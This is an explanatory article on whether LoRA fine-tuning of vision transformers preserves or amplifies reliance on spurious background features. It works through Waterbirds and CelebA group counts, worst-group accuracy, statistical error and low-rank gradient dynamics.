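# LoRA fine-tuning of vision transformers and reliance on spurious features

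## Background: vision transformers, LoRA and shortcuts

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a large pretrained neural network to a new task by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Researchers at Microsoft introduced it for language models in 2021, and people now also use it on image models such as the vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of small square patches. Full fine-tuning, the older alternative, continues training every weight and requires more computing resources.

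A model adapted with LoRA or full fine-tuning can learn to rely on a spurious feature, or shortcut. For example, a classifier meant to separate waterbirds from landbirds may rely on the lake behind the bird, because lakes and waterbirds appear together in most of its training photographs. This shortcut fails when a duck stands on a lawn. People mostly choose LoRA to save compute and memory, but those savings don't indicate whether the adapted model will rely on shortcuts more or less than a fully fine-tuned one. Answering that takes some knowledge of which parts of the network each method changes and how models learn shortcuts.

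### From image patches to a prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT). The model cuts an image into square patches of fixed size. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, which has 768 entries in the Base version, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no part of the image, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image.

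The sequence then passes through 12 layers of the same design, each with a self-attention block and a small feedforward network (MLP). In the attention block, three weight matrices multiply every vector to produce a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows into the first. Twelve attention heads do this in parallel, and an output matrix combines their results into a single vector of width 768. The MLP processes each token separately, using one matrix to widen the vector to 3,072 entries and, after a nonlinear function, another to narrow it again. Each block adds its result to its input, so a layer modifies the representation rather than replacing it.

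After the last layer, a linear classification head maps the class token's vector to one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Moving to a new task means replacing the pretrained head with a new one that has one output for each of the task's classes.

In convolutional networks, the older standard in vision, each unit takes input from only a small neighbourhood of the layer below. Self-attention in a ViT is global, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, so a shortcut feature such as a patch of lake at the edge of the frame can influence the class token in the first layer. Nothing in the architecture favours the bird over the lake. The query and key matrices determine how much each patch contributes, and they are among the matrices that people most often adapt with LoRA.

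### What each method trains

In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sort the ways to adapt a ViT by how much of the network they change. Full fine-tuning updates the whole network. A linear probe trains only the new head and leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so it is the frozen-feature baseline for any claim about what adaptation did. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of parameters and leaves most pretrained weights frozen. Some PEFT methods insert small trainable modules between the layers, and one updates only the bias terms. LoRA is probably the best-known PEFT method.

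Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods such as LoRA can be more accurate than full fine-tuning. On VTAB-1K, a set of 19 image classification tasks with 1,000 training images each, Mai and colleagues carefully tuned the PEFT methods and measured average accuracies of 61.9% for the linear probe, 70.0% for full fine-tuning and 76.5% for LoRA. They also found that PEFT methods with nearly equal accuracy made different mistakes, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that two adapted models use the same features.

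LoRA works on one weight matrix at a time. Write W₀ for a pretrained matrix with d rows and k columns, and x for the vector that enters it. The original layer computes h = W₀x. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, add a second path:

h = W₀x + (s/r)BAx

Here A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is usually far smaller than d or k. A compresses the input to r numbers, and B expands those to the layer's full output width. The update can therefore respond to at most r independent directions in the input and move the output along at most r directions. The scaling constant s (Hu and colleagues write α) sets the strength of the update, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune other settings when r changes.

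Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the pretrained one, apart from its new head. Gradient descent then changes A and B, while W₀ stays frozen. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a documentation page for the widely used PEFT library, describes this initialization as the default.

The chain rule relates LoRA's updates to full fine-tuning. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weight matrix, which full fine-tuning would use to update that matrix. In LoRA, B receives the gradient (s/r)GAᵀ and A receives (s/r)BᵀG. Since B starts at zero, A's gradient is zero at the first step and only B changes. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapter as a compressor of the full gradient. The same training error drives both methods, but LoRA limits the weight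 update to a much lower rank.

Once training ends, one can compute W = W₀ + (s/r)BA and store the result in place of W₀. The merged network has the same shape as the original and takes the same compute to run, which makes it convenient to deploy. It also has the same architecture as a fully fine-tuned model, so any difference in how the two respond to the lake comes from the values of their weights. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning when it is applied to all weight matrices, the biases are trained too, and r is set to the rank of those matrices.

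Across more than 3,000 experiments on language and image tasks, He and colleagues found LoRA and its variants far more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. If a comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning uses the same learning rate for both, its results may reflect how well that rate suits each method.

### Counting the trained parameters

The standard small model is ViT-B/16, the Base version with 16-pixel patches and about 86 million parameters. Suppose LoRA at rank 16 adapts the query and key matrices, both 768 by 768, in all 12 layers:

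- per matrix: 16 × (768 + 768) = 24,576 parameters
- over 2 × 12 = 24 matrices: 24 × 24,576 = 589,824 parameters

That is about 0.7% of the model. The updates to all 24 matrices together happen to have exactly as many parameters as one of those matrices (768 × 768).

Hugging Face's tutorial *Image classification using LoRA* provides a check. Its ViT has 85,876,325 parameters without LoRA and 86,466,149 with it at rank 16, a difference of 589,824. (The tutorial adapts queries and values rather than queries and keys, but the shapes are the same.) It reports 667,493 trainable parameters because it also trains the classification head, which has 77,669 parameters (101 classes times 768 weights, plus 101 biases).

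Published counts treat the head in different ways. *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) reports 0.7240% trainable parameters for rank 16 on the queries and keys of a ViT-B/16, a figure that fits the adapter plus a 47-class head. Mai and colleagues list the linear probe at zero tunable parameters, so their count must leave the head out. For a two-class bird task the difference is tiny:

| Method | Query and key matrices | Value, output and MLP matrices | Head | Trained parameters |
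|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | frozen | frozen | trained | 1,538 |
| LoRA, rank 16 on queries and keys | frozen, with a trained BA added | frozen | trained | 591,362 |
| Full fine-tuning | trained | trained | trained | about 85.8 million |

Although the head is small, it sets how much each feature in the class token's vector counts toward "waterbird". If the pretrained features already encode water, training the head alone on biased photographs can produce a classifier that relies on water.

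### Shortcuts, core features and groups

The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a benchmark dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built it by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have land.

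A core feature, such as a bird's shape, helps define the class. A shortcut predicts the label in the training data but does not help define the class, so predictions based on it fail when the correlation no longer holds. Terminology varies considerably between papers. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), for example, divides an image's features into invariant and environmental ones, which is nearly the same distinction.

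Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. Water is a shortcut for naming the bird, but it would be a core feature for telling lakes from forests. A network pretrained for general use can be expected to encode water, so finding water in its features is weak evidence that it relies on water to name the bird. It relies on the background if its answer changes when the background changes and the bird stays the same.

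A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups:

- waterbirds on water
- waterbirds on land
- landbirds on land
- landbirds on water

Most of the training images follow the correlation, showing waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. A model that classifies birds by the background does well on these images and badly on the other groups, but its average accuracy is still high. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, that reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

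### Where a shortcut comes from

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds shortcut into the fine-tuning data. A model can also start fine-tuning with a shortcut it learned in pretraining.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested whether a planted shortcut would survive when a network was adapted to new tasks. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted the network to other tasks whose training images contained no squares. Adding the square to test images still caused errors. The effect was large with a linear probe and smaller with full fine-tuning.

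Their explanation starts from a linear classifier. Each gradient step adds a multiple of some training image to the weights, so the weights can change only along directions that the fine-tuning images span. If the yellow square lies outside that span, training on those images doesn't change the classifier's response to it. Deep networks are more complicated, but fine-tuning them also seems unlikely to correct a reliance on a feature that is absent from the new data.

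Salman and colleagues also tested target data that contained the yellow square, spreading it evenly over all classes so that it was useless as a cue. Full fine-tuning then removed the model's dependence on the square, but the linear probe did not. The square is an artificial shortcut, and in the basic experiment, full fine-tuning left less of it behind in other architectures than in the ResNet-18. But the team also found natural cases. Models pretrained on ordinary ImageNet reacted to chain-link patterns after adaptation to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes with no fences among them, while models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not.

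Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to classify the gender of faces and three others on less gendered attributes, then fine-tuned all layers of each on 1,024 images to recognise 11 facial attributes. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men. For seven attributes, the gender-pretrained model was no more biased than the other three. For the remaining four, such as bags under the eyes, the bias carried over. More bias carried over when the attribute was correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. Less carried over with more fine-tuning data, and the choice of pretrained model no longer mattered at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

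The two origins of shortcuts therefore interact. An inherited shortcut lasts longer when it also helps on the new data, and a model picks up a correlation in the new data more easily when it already learned the feature in pretraining. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) gives some evidence of the same pattern in a vision transformer. CLIP ViT-B/32, which was pretrained on image-caption pairs, kept its pretraining biases after fine-tuning on COCO, while fine-tuning on the much larger Open Images could introduce new ones.

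Wang and Russakovsky suspect that frozen layers explain why Salman and colleagues saw biases persist even in balanced data. LoRA freezes W₀, as a probe does, but the matrix the layer applies, W₀ + (s/r)BA, changes during training, as in full fine-tuning. Neither team tested LoRA, and its reliance on a shortcut may not fall between that of a probe and full fine-tuning, because reliance need not rise or fall steadily from one to the other.

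### Why "preserves or amplifies" is two questions

For an inherited shortcut, the natural baseline is a probe on the frozen features. LoRA preserves the shortcut if the fine-tuned model relies on it about as much as the probe does, and amplifies it if the model relies on it more. For a shortcut in the fine-tuning data, a fully fine-tuned model is a more useful baseline, because any method that fits biased data will probably absorb some of the bias, and the choice is between methods.

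Whether LoRA increases or reduces reliance on spurious features can depend on the baseline. In an invented example, a probe on frozen features mislabels 40 of 100 waterbirds on land because of the background, a LoRA model mislabels 30, and a fully fine-tuned model mislabels 20. LoRA has then reduced reliance on the background relative to the probe but amplified it relative to full fine-tuning, so the claim that "LoRA amplifies shortcuts" is meaningless without a stated baseline.

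If LoRA changes the pretrained features less than full fine-tuning does, the model might be less likely to learn a new shortcut from the fine-tuning data but, for the same reason, more likely to keep an old one. If the probe's head is trained on the biased bird photographs, part of the probe's reliance on shortcuts comes from that training rather than from pretraining.

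## Measuring whether LoRA preserves or amplifies a shortcut

A claim about LoRA and shortcuts needs two baselines, a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned model. One experiment can supply both by training them and a LoRA model from the same pretrained weights, on images where the shortcut usually agrees with the label. The test set includes many images where the shortcut and label conflict, and accuracy on those images indicates how much each model relies on the shortcut.

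### The three-model comparison

1. Choose a dataset that records both the class and the value of the shortcut for every test image.
2. From one pretrained checkpoint, train a new head alone (the frozen-feature baseline), a LoRA adapter with a new head, and the whole network. Use the same training images each time.
3. Tune the learning rate and the stopping point separately for each model, but by the same rule.
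4. Measure accuracy on every test group, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. Compare the models' worst-group accuracy and group gap.

The LoRA model and the fully fine-tuned model have to start from the same checkpoint because pretraining alone can change the result substantially. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) trained a Base-size ViT on Waterbirds by minimizing the average loss in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*. Its worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-1K and 69.9% with one pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K. If the two models started from different checkpoints, the experiment could show a difference of about 20 points that had nothing to do with LoRA.

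Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and the group gap is the distance from there to the average. Writing Acc_g for the accuracy on group g:

worst-group accuracy = min over all g of Acc_g

group gap = average accuracy − worst-group accuracy

Higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap both suggest less reliance on the shortcut. Three models can be ranked by worst-group accuracy in six ways, excluding ties. The last two rows of the table cover results where LoRA and the frozen-feature baseline are equal within experimental error.

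| Worst-group accuracy, best first | LoRA against the frozen-feature baseline | LoRA against full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| frozen, LoRA, full | amplifies | relies less |
| frozen, full, LoRA | amplifies | amplifies |
| LoRA, frozen, full | relies less | relies less |
| LoRA, full, frozen | relies less | relies less |
| full, LoRA, frozen | relies less | amplifies |
| full, frozen, LoRA | amplifies | amplifies |
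| full, then LoRA and frozen about equal | preserves | amplifies |
| LoRA and frozen about equal, then full | preserves | relies less |

Lower worst-group accuracy doesn't always mean more reliance on the shortcut, although the table is based on that assumption. A probe on weak features may misclassify many birds whatever the background. Comparing groups within a class helps separate the two explanations. A model that recognizes 95% of waterbirds on water and 75% on land loses 20 points when the background changes, whereas one that recognizes 75% on both has a problem with waterbirds in general. It is therefore worth publishing the accuracy for every group, not only the lowest.

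### Datasets with known groups

Waterbirds, CelebA and Animals are three image datasets that researchers have used to test LoRA on shortcuts.

**Waterbirds** combines birds from CUB, a set of photographs labelled by species, with backgrounds from the Places dataset, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes. Seabirds and waterfowl form the waterbird class, and all other species are landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, compared with half in the validation and test sets.

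**CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and gender is the shortcut because very few of the blond people in the training set are men.

**Animals**, also known as SpuCoAnimals, has four classes taken from ImageNet: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Each class is correlated with a type of background, such as indoor scenes for small dogs, which makes eight groups. There are 42,000 training images, 2,100 validation images and 4,000 test images. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports that ordinary training reached 80.3% accuracy on average but 8.3% on the worst group. A checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of these images with more detailed labels, which could inflate the accuracy of the frozen-feature baseline.

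These are the group counts for Waterbirds and CelebA:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA: non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA: non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
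| CelebA: blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA: blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Some published versions of the Waterbirds counts contain errors. Ye and colleagues give 2,225 test images for each landbird group instead of 2,255, which brings the test set to 5,734 images instead of 5,794. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, give the correct 2,255 but list 1,018 training images of waterbirds on water, which leaves the training set 39 short. The totals for CUB support the counts in the table above. *ExMap* (2024) explains that Waterbirds keeps CUB's official training and test split and sets aside 20% of the training images for validation. CUB has 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images. In the table, the 4,795 training and 1,199 validation images add up to 5,994, and the test images add up to 5,794.

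CelebA needs more care than Waterbirds because its classes are so unequal. A classifier that labels every picture "non-blond" is right on 85% of the training set but wrong on every blond man, so its worst-group accuracy is zero even though it doesn't use gender. It is also wrong on every blond woman, so accuracy on that group distinguishes it from a classifier that relies on gender. Papers also train on different versions of CelebA. Yazdan Parast and colleagues, for instance, keep only 24,267 non-blond images to make the two classes equal in size, so worst-group accuracies from that version aren't comparable with those from the full set.

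A general claim needs more than one dataset, because methods that do best on one shortcut benchmark can do poorly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reported this, and also found that some benchmarks don't meaningfully measure a method's performance. It recommends choosing the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. For backgrounds, another option is *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a set of about 152,000 dog pictures made with a text-to-image model, with easy, medium and hard versions. Some versions tie groups of classes to groups of backgrounds, so that no single background identifies a breed.

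### Waterbirds worked through

Consider a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. In training it is right about the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water:

(3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 4,555 / 4,795 = 95.0%

A classifier that predicts from the background alone misclassifies all 240 Waterbirds training images whose background and label conflict. On the test set, its accuracy is 100% on the two groups where background and label agree and 0% on the two where they conflict. Its plain average accuracy is (2,255 + 642) / 5,794 = 50%, so the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy is 50 points.

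However, some papers compute average accuracy by weighting each test group by its share of the training set. With this weighting, the same classifier has an average of 95% and a gap of 95 points. Sagawa and colleagues must have weighted the average for their ResNet-50, which they report as 97.3%, with 60.0% on the worst group. Even if the worst group is one of the small ones, with 642 images, a 40% error rate means 257 errors. With that many errors in 5,794 test images, the unweighted average can be at most 95.6%.

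Differences in group gaps between papers can come mostly from how each paper computes average accuracy. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, Ye and colleagues report 97.3% on average and 72.6% on the worst group, a gap of 24.7 points. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report 90.2% and 74.6%, a gap of 15.6 points. The worst-group accuracies differ by only 2 points, so most of the difference in the gaps comes from the averages. Comparing group gaps therefore calls for checking how each paper computed its average, and worst-group accuracy is safer to compare across papers.

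Only 1,113 of the 4,795 training images (23.2%) show waterbirds, although Ye and colleagues describe the classes as nearly balanced. Waterbirds on land are therefore at a disadvantage both because their background conflicts with their label and because their label is the rarer one.

### How large a difference has to be

The worst group is often a small one, which makes its accuracy imprecise. If a model is right with probability p on each of n test images, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 75% accuracy on 642 waterbirds on land:

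√(0.75 × 0.25 / 642) = 0.017, or 1.7 points

The 95% confidence interval is then about 71.7% to 78.3%. At the same accuracy, the standard error for the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set is 3.2 points.

Treating the two models' measurements as independent gives a standard error of √2 × 1.7 = 2.4 points for their difference, so a difference of less than about 5 points would be inconclusive. A paired comparison can be more precise because both models classify the same images. Suppose, in an invented example, that only the LoRA model is right on 30 of the 642 images and only the fully fine-tuned model is right on 50. The difference is 20 images, or 3.1 points. Only the 80 images on which exactly one model is right contribute to this difference, and its standard error falls to √(80 − 20²/642) / 642, or 1.4 points. The difference is then 2.2 standard errors instead of 1.3. This calculation requires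 each model's prediction for every image, which is a good reason to save them.

Taking a minimum also biases worst-group accuracy slightly downward. When two groups are equally hard, one will look worse by chance, and its accuracy becomes the worst-group accuracy. The worst group may also differ between models, in which case their scores come from different sets of birds.

Training also introduces variation. A new random seed changes the starting values of the head and of LoRA's matrix A, and the order of the training images. For LoRA at rank 16 on a ViT-B/16, *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* reports a spread in worst-group accuracy of ±0.9 points on Waterbirds, ±3.5 on CelebA and ±8.1 on Animals. Average accuracy varied by no more than ±1.2 points on any of the three datasets. A single run per method on Animals would therefore be very weak evidence about LoRA. If ±8.1 is a standard deviation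 over three runs, even their mean has a standard error of 4.7 points. More training runs would reduce that part of the error, but a larger test set would not.

### What makes a comparison unfair

**Learning rate.** Using the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning can favour one method. He and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* uses a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning in its speech experiments, but lists only one learning rate, 0.005, for its image experiments.

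The learning rate may also affect reliance on the shortcut directly. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted artificial shortcuts in training images and found that convolutional networks learned them less completely at lower learning rates. We don't know whether the same holds for an adapted vision transformer, but the possibility is a reason to test each method at several learning rates and report worst-group accuracy for all of them, to show whether any advantage for LoRA holds at more than one rate.

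**Training length.** Sagawa and colleagues studied group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Large networks could fit every training group perfectly and still fail on some groups at test time. Stopping early, or adding a strong penalty on large weights, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on two image tasks and one language task. Ordinary fine-tuning might respond less to these changes, but a difference between a LoRA model trained for 5 epochs and a fully fine-tuned one trained for 50 could still come from training time. Training both for the same number of epochs doesn't fully solve this, because they may fit the training data at different speeds. Recording training loss and worst-group accuracy after every epoch lets a reader compare the models at equal length and at equal fit.

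A classifier with higher average accuracy tends to do better on every group. Suppose LoRA scores 90% on average and 75% on the worst group, while full fine-tuning scores 94% and 79%. Both gaps are 15 points, so full fine-tuning's higher worst-group accuracy may come from recognizing birds better in general rather than from relying less on the shortcut. Comparing checkpoints with about the same average accuracy would give clearer evidence about the shortcut.

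The group gap has the opposite weakness. A model that performs poorly on every group can have a small gap, and one that guesses at random has almost none, so both numbers are needed.

A researcher usually trains many versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Ye and colleagues tested selecting models by average accuracy, accuracy on the worst class, and accuracy on the worst group. Only worst-group selection requires group labels, and it directly favours versions that rely less on the shortcut. A comparison between two methods is therefore unfair if one model is selected by worst-group accuracy and the other by average accuracy.

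Selecting a model by average accuracy can also affect how much it relies on the shortcut. This rule discourages the shortcut much more strongly on Waterbirds than on CelebA. Half of the Waterbirds validation images have a conflicting background, so a classifier that uses only the background scores 50% there, below almost any other candidate. In CelebA, blond men make up 182 of 19,867 validation images, so errors on them barely change the average. If a developer's validation photographs were as biased as the training photographs, selecting by average accuracy would not discourage the shortcut.

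Small validation groups also add noise to the choice of version. With 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, the standard error at 75% accuracy is 3.8 percentage points, so the version that scores best on that group may do so by chance. The final accuracy should come from test images not used to choose the version.

### Tests that change the image

Comparing accuracy across groups means comparing images of different birds on different backgrounds. Tests that change one part of an image and keep the rest give more direct evidence about which features the model uses.

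**Swapped backgrounds.** CUB includes pixel-level masks of each bird, so one can move a bird from a forest to a lake without altering the bird. The share of predictions that change directly measures reliance on the background. It is 0% for a classifier that uses only the bird and 100% for one that uses only the type of background. Cutting and pasting leaves visible edges, so the test needs a control in which the bird moves from one forest to another. Prediction changes in the control come from the editing or from details of the scene, and one can compare them with those from land-to-water swaps.

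Datasets without masks require more work, though perhaps not much more. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trained a detector on 287 images with patches hand-labelled as bird or background, then used it to separate the two across the whole Waterbirds training set. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) uses ImageNet-9, a ready-made set that varies foregrounds and backgrounds in a similar way. A background test can detect reliance on the background, but not on a shortcut in the object itself, such as a bird's typical pose. It also doesn't apply to CelebA, because gender can't be cut out of a face the way a background can be cut out of an image.

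A researcher can add a small mark to the training images and control how well it predicts the label. With two equally common classes, the mark can agree with the label in anywhere from 50% of images, where it is useless, to 100%, where it is a perfect shortcut. Training the three models at several levels in this range shows how strong the correlation must be before each begins to use the mark. This is more informative than training on Waterbirds, where the correlation is fixed at 95%.

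Suhail and colleagues used cues based on position and brightness and tested their models on images with and without them. When the cue was present, vision transformers, especially those without position vectors, made almost no use of the images' real content. The study did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, but its design would work for that comparison. Testing without the cue shows whether a model depends on it. A harder third test set, in which the cue points to the wrong class, would show whether the cue outweighs the real content.

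Adding a mark to the fine-tuning images tests whether a method picks up a new shortcut. To test an inherited shortcut, the mark has to be in the pretraining data, as in the yellow-square experiments of Salman and colleagues.

An artificial mark may also be a poor substitute for a lake. It is simple, always looks the same and is probably rare in pretraining images, whereas pretrained features already encode water well. If LoRA favours features that are common in pretraining, the tuned model could rely little on an unfamiliar mark but heavily on water. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) uses a more natural shortcut. It draws training sets of 2,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so that a main object and a second object each appear in half of the pictures. Across these sets, the share of pictures with the second object that also contain the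 main one ranges from 2.5% to 97.5%. A classifier that looked only for the second object would have an accuracy equal to that share. The paper also notes that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it, so the model still needs a test after training.

**Detection from patch tokens.** A ViT can process an image with some of its patches missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to find which parts of an image a prediction depends on. For an image that the model classifies correctly, they record its confidence in the true class, ŷ. Then they remove patch token k, one of the 196, and run the model again to get a new confidence, ŷ₋ₖ. The influence of patch k is ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ. If they painted the patch grey instead, the model might react to the grey.

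A box around the object divides the patches into an inside and an outside set, and two ratios compare them:

A-TSI = mean influence outside the box / mean influence inside

M-TSI = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside

A ratio below 1 means that the patches inside the box matter more, and a ratio above 1 suggests a shortcut. A-TSI and M-TSI can disagree on the same image. If the mean influence is 0.001 outside the box and 0.004 inside, A-TSI is 0.25. But if the most influential patch outside is a patch of lake at 0.03, and the most influential bird patch is at 0.02, M-TSI is 1.5. M-TSI is therefore more useful for a small, concentrated cue such as a watermark. In tests on ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that reliance on patches outside the box differed substantially between models with the same architecture but different training. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning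 is meant to detect this kind of difference.

The method needs no group labels and can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. But a high ratio shows only that the model relies on something outside the box, which could be a second object that belongs to the class. A box around a bird also encloses some background, so on Waterbirds the pixel masks would be more exact.

Removing one patch at a time misses effects that depend on several patches together, which matters for large backgrounds. If water fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99, so each patch may seem to have almost no influence even when the prediction depends on the water. The method also uses only images that the model classifies correctly, which excludes the waterbirds on land that it misclassified as landbirds. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that a model does not rely on the background, and a background swap is the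 better test.

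## Why low-rank and full updates may learn different features

LoRA and full fine-tuning respond to the same training errors, so it isn't obvious why one of them would favour the lake in the background over the bird. The algebra of a single layer shows that, with plain gradient descent, LoRA's first step has no built-in preference between features, so any preference must develop later or come from the limit on rank. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Most of the evidence comes from language models, convolutional networks or simplified mathematical models, and the explanations conflict on shortcuts that are new to the model.

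### The first training step

Suppose both methods start from the same weights, including the same new head, and process the same batch of photographs. Because B starts at zero, the gradient G is the same for both methods, and in LoRA only B changes at this step, by −η(s/r)GAᵀ, where η is the learning rate. The weight changes are:

full fine-tuning: ΔW = −ηG

LoRA: ΔW = −η(s/r)² GAᵀA

In the derivation given in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), the low-rank update differs in form from the full update only by the factor AᵀA, a k × k matrix of rank r. When r is much smaller than k, the random rows of A are nearly orthogonal, so multiplying the gradient G by AᵀA approximately projects it onto the r input directions that those rows span, apart from a change of scale. At rank 16 in a layer of width 768, the projection keeps on average 16/768, or about 2%,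 of the gradient's squared norm.

This loss doesn't favour any feature on average. If the entries of A are independent, with mean zero and variance v, the average of AᵀA is rv times the identity matrix. The average LoRA step is then −η(s²v/r)G. It points in the same direction as the full step but has a different length, which is one more reason to tune the two learning rates separately.

This average is over random seeds, but a single run draws A only once, and A's rows may happen to align better with the lake than with the bird. For Gaussian A, the strength of LoRA's first response to any one input direction varies between seeds with a relative standard deviation of about √(2/r), which is 35% at rank 16 and 141% at rank 1. Much of this variation should average out across the 24 adapted matrices of a typical ViT, but it's a reason to run more seeds at low rank.

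The derivation also covers only the matrices that LoRA adapts. If those are the query and key matrices, LoRA can change which patches the class token attends to, while full fine-tuning also changes the value matrices and the MLPs. A difference in learned features could therefore come from where LoRA is applied rather than from its rank.

Most people train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which changes the result. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so full fine-tuning changes every weight by the same amount. LoRA's first step uses the signs of GAᵀ. For Gaussian A, a short calculation shows that each row of LoRA's average step is proportional to the same row of G divided by its length. LoRA's average step therefore keeps the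 relative sizes of the entries within a row, while full fine-tuning's step discards them. With Adam, the two methods could favour different features from the start, although this calculation doesn't show which would rely more on the shortcut.

### How a preference can grow

After the first step, B is no longer zero, so A starts to change too. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) splits the change in a LoRA layer's output into linear terms, where one matrix changes and the other stays fixed, and a multiplicative term, where both change. When both matrices can change, the gap between strong and weak features can widen.

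The singular value decomposition splits the gradient into a sum of pieces. Each piece responds to one input direction and moves the output along one output direction, and its singular value σ measures its strength. Suppose the gradient stays fixed and contains a shortcut piece with σ = 3 and a core piece with σ = 1. Under full fine-tuning, both parts of the update grow steadily, so the shortcut part stays three times as large as the core part.

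In LoRA, B grows along the output direction of each gradient component at a rate proportional to A's size along the input direction, and A grows there at a rate proportional to B's size. With very small steps and a scaling factor s/r of 1, the update along a component with singular value σ grows in proportion to sinh(2σt), where t is training time. If σ is 3 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature, the ratio of the shortcut update to the core update is 3.2 at t = 0.1, 8.5 at t = 0.5 and 56 at t = 1.

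Real training will be much less extreme. By t = 1, A's component along the shortcut has grown tenfold, a large change for a fine-tuning run. The gradient along a direction also shrinks as the model learns that direction. On Waterbirds, once a model uses the background, most of the remaining error comes from images that conflict with it. The model could then learn the bird's shape from those images if training lasts long enough. A deep network also multiplies its layers together under full fine-tuning, so strong features can grow faster than weak ones there too.

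Training only B, with A frozen at its random starting values, would remove this effect but keep the rank limit. If this version relied less on the shortcut than ordinary LoRA at the same rank, growth in both matrices would be a likely cause of the difference.

### What a rank limit leaves out

The rank limit can favour either the shortcut or the core feature, depending on which one is more concentrated. In another invented example, unlimited training would produce an update with one shortcut direction of singular value 3 and eight core directions of singular value 1. An update's squared size is the sum of its squared singular values, here 9 + 8 = 17. The best approximation at a lower rank keeps the largest singular values:

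| Rank | Squared size kept | Shortcut kept | Core feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/17 (53%) | all | none |
| 5 | 13/17 (76%) | all | half |
| 9 | 17/17 (100%) | all | all |

In the reverse case, the core feature has singular value 3 and the shortcut is spread over eight directions of value 1. A rank-1 update then keeps all of the core feature and none of the shortcut. So neither a low rank nor truncating the singular values of a finished update prevents or causes reliance on shortcuts by itself.

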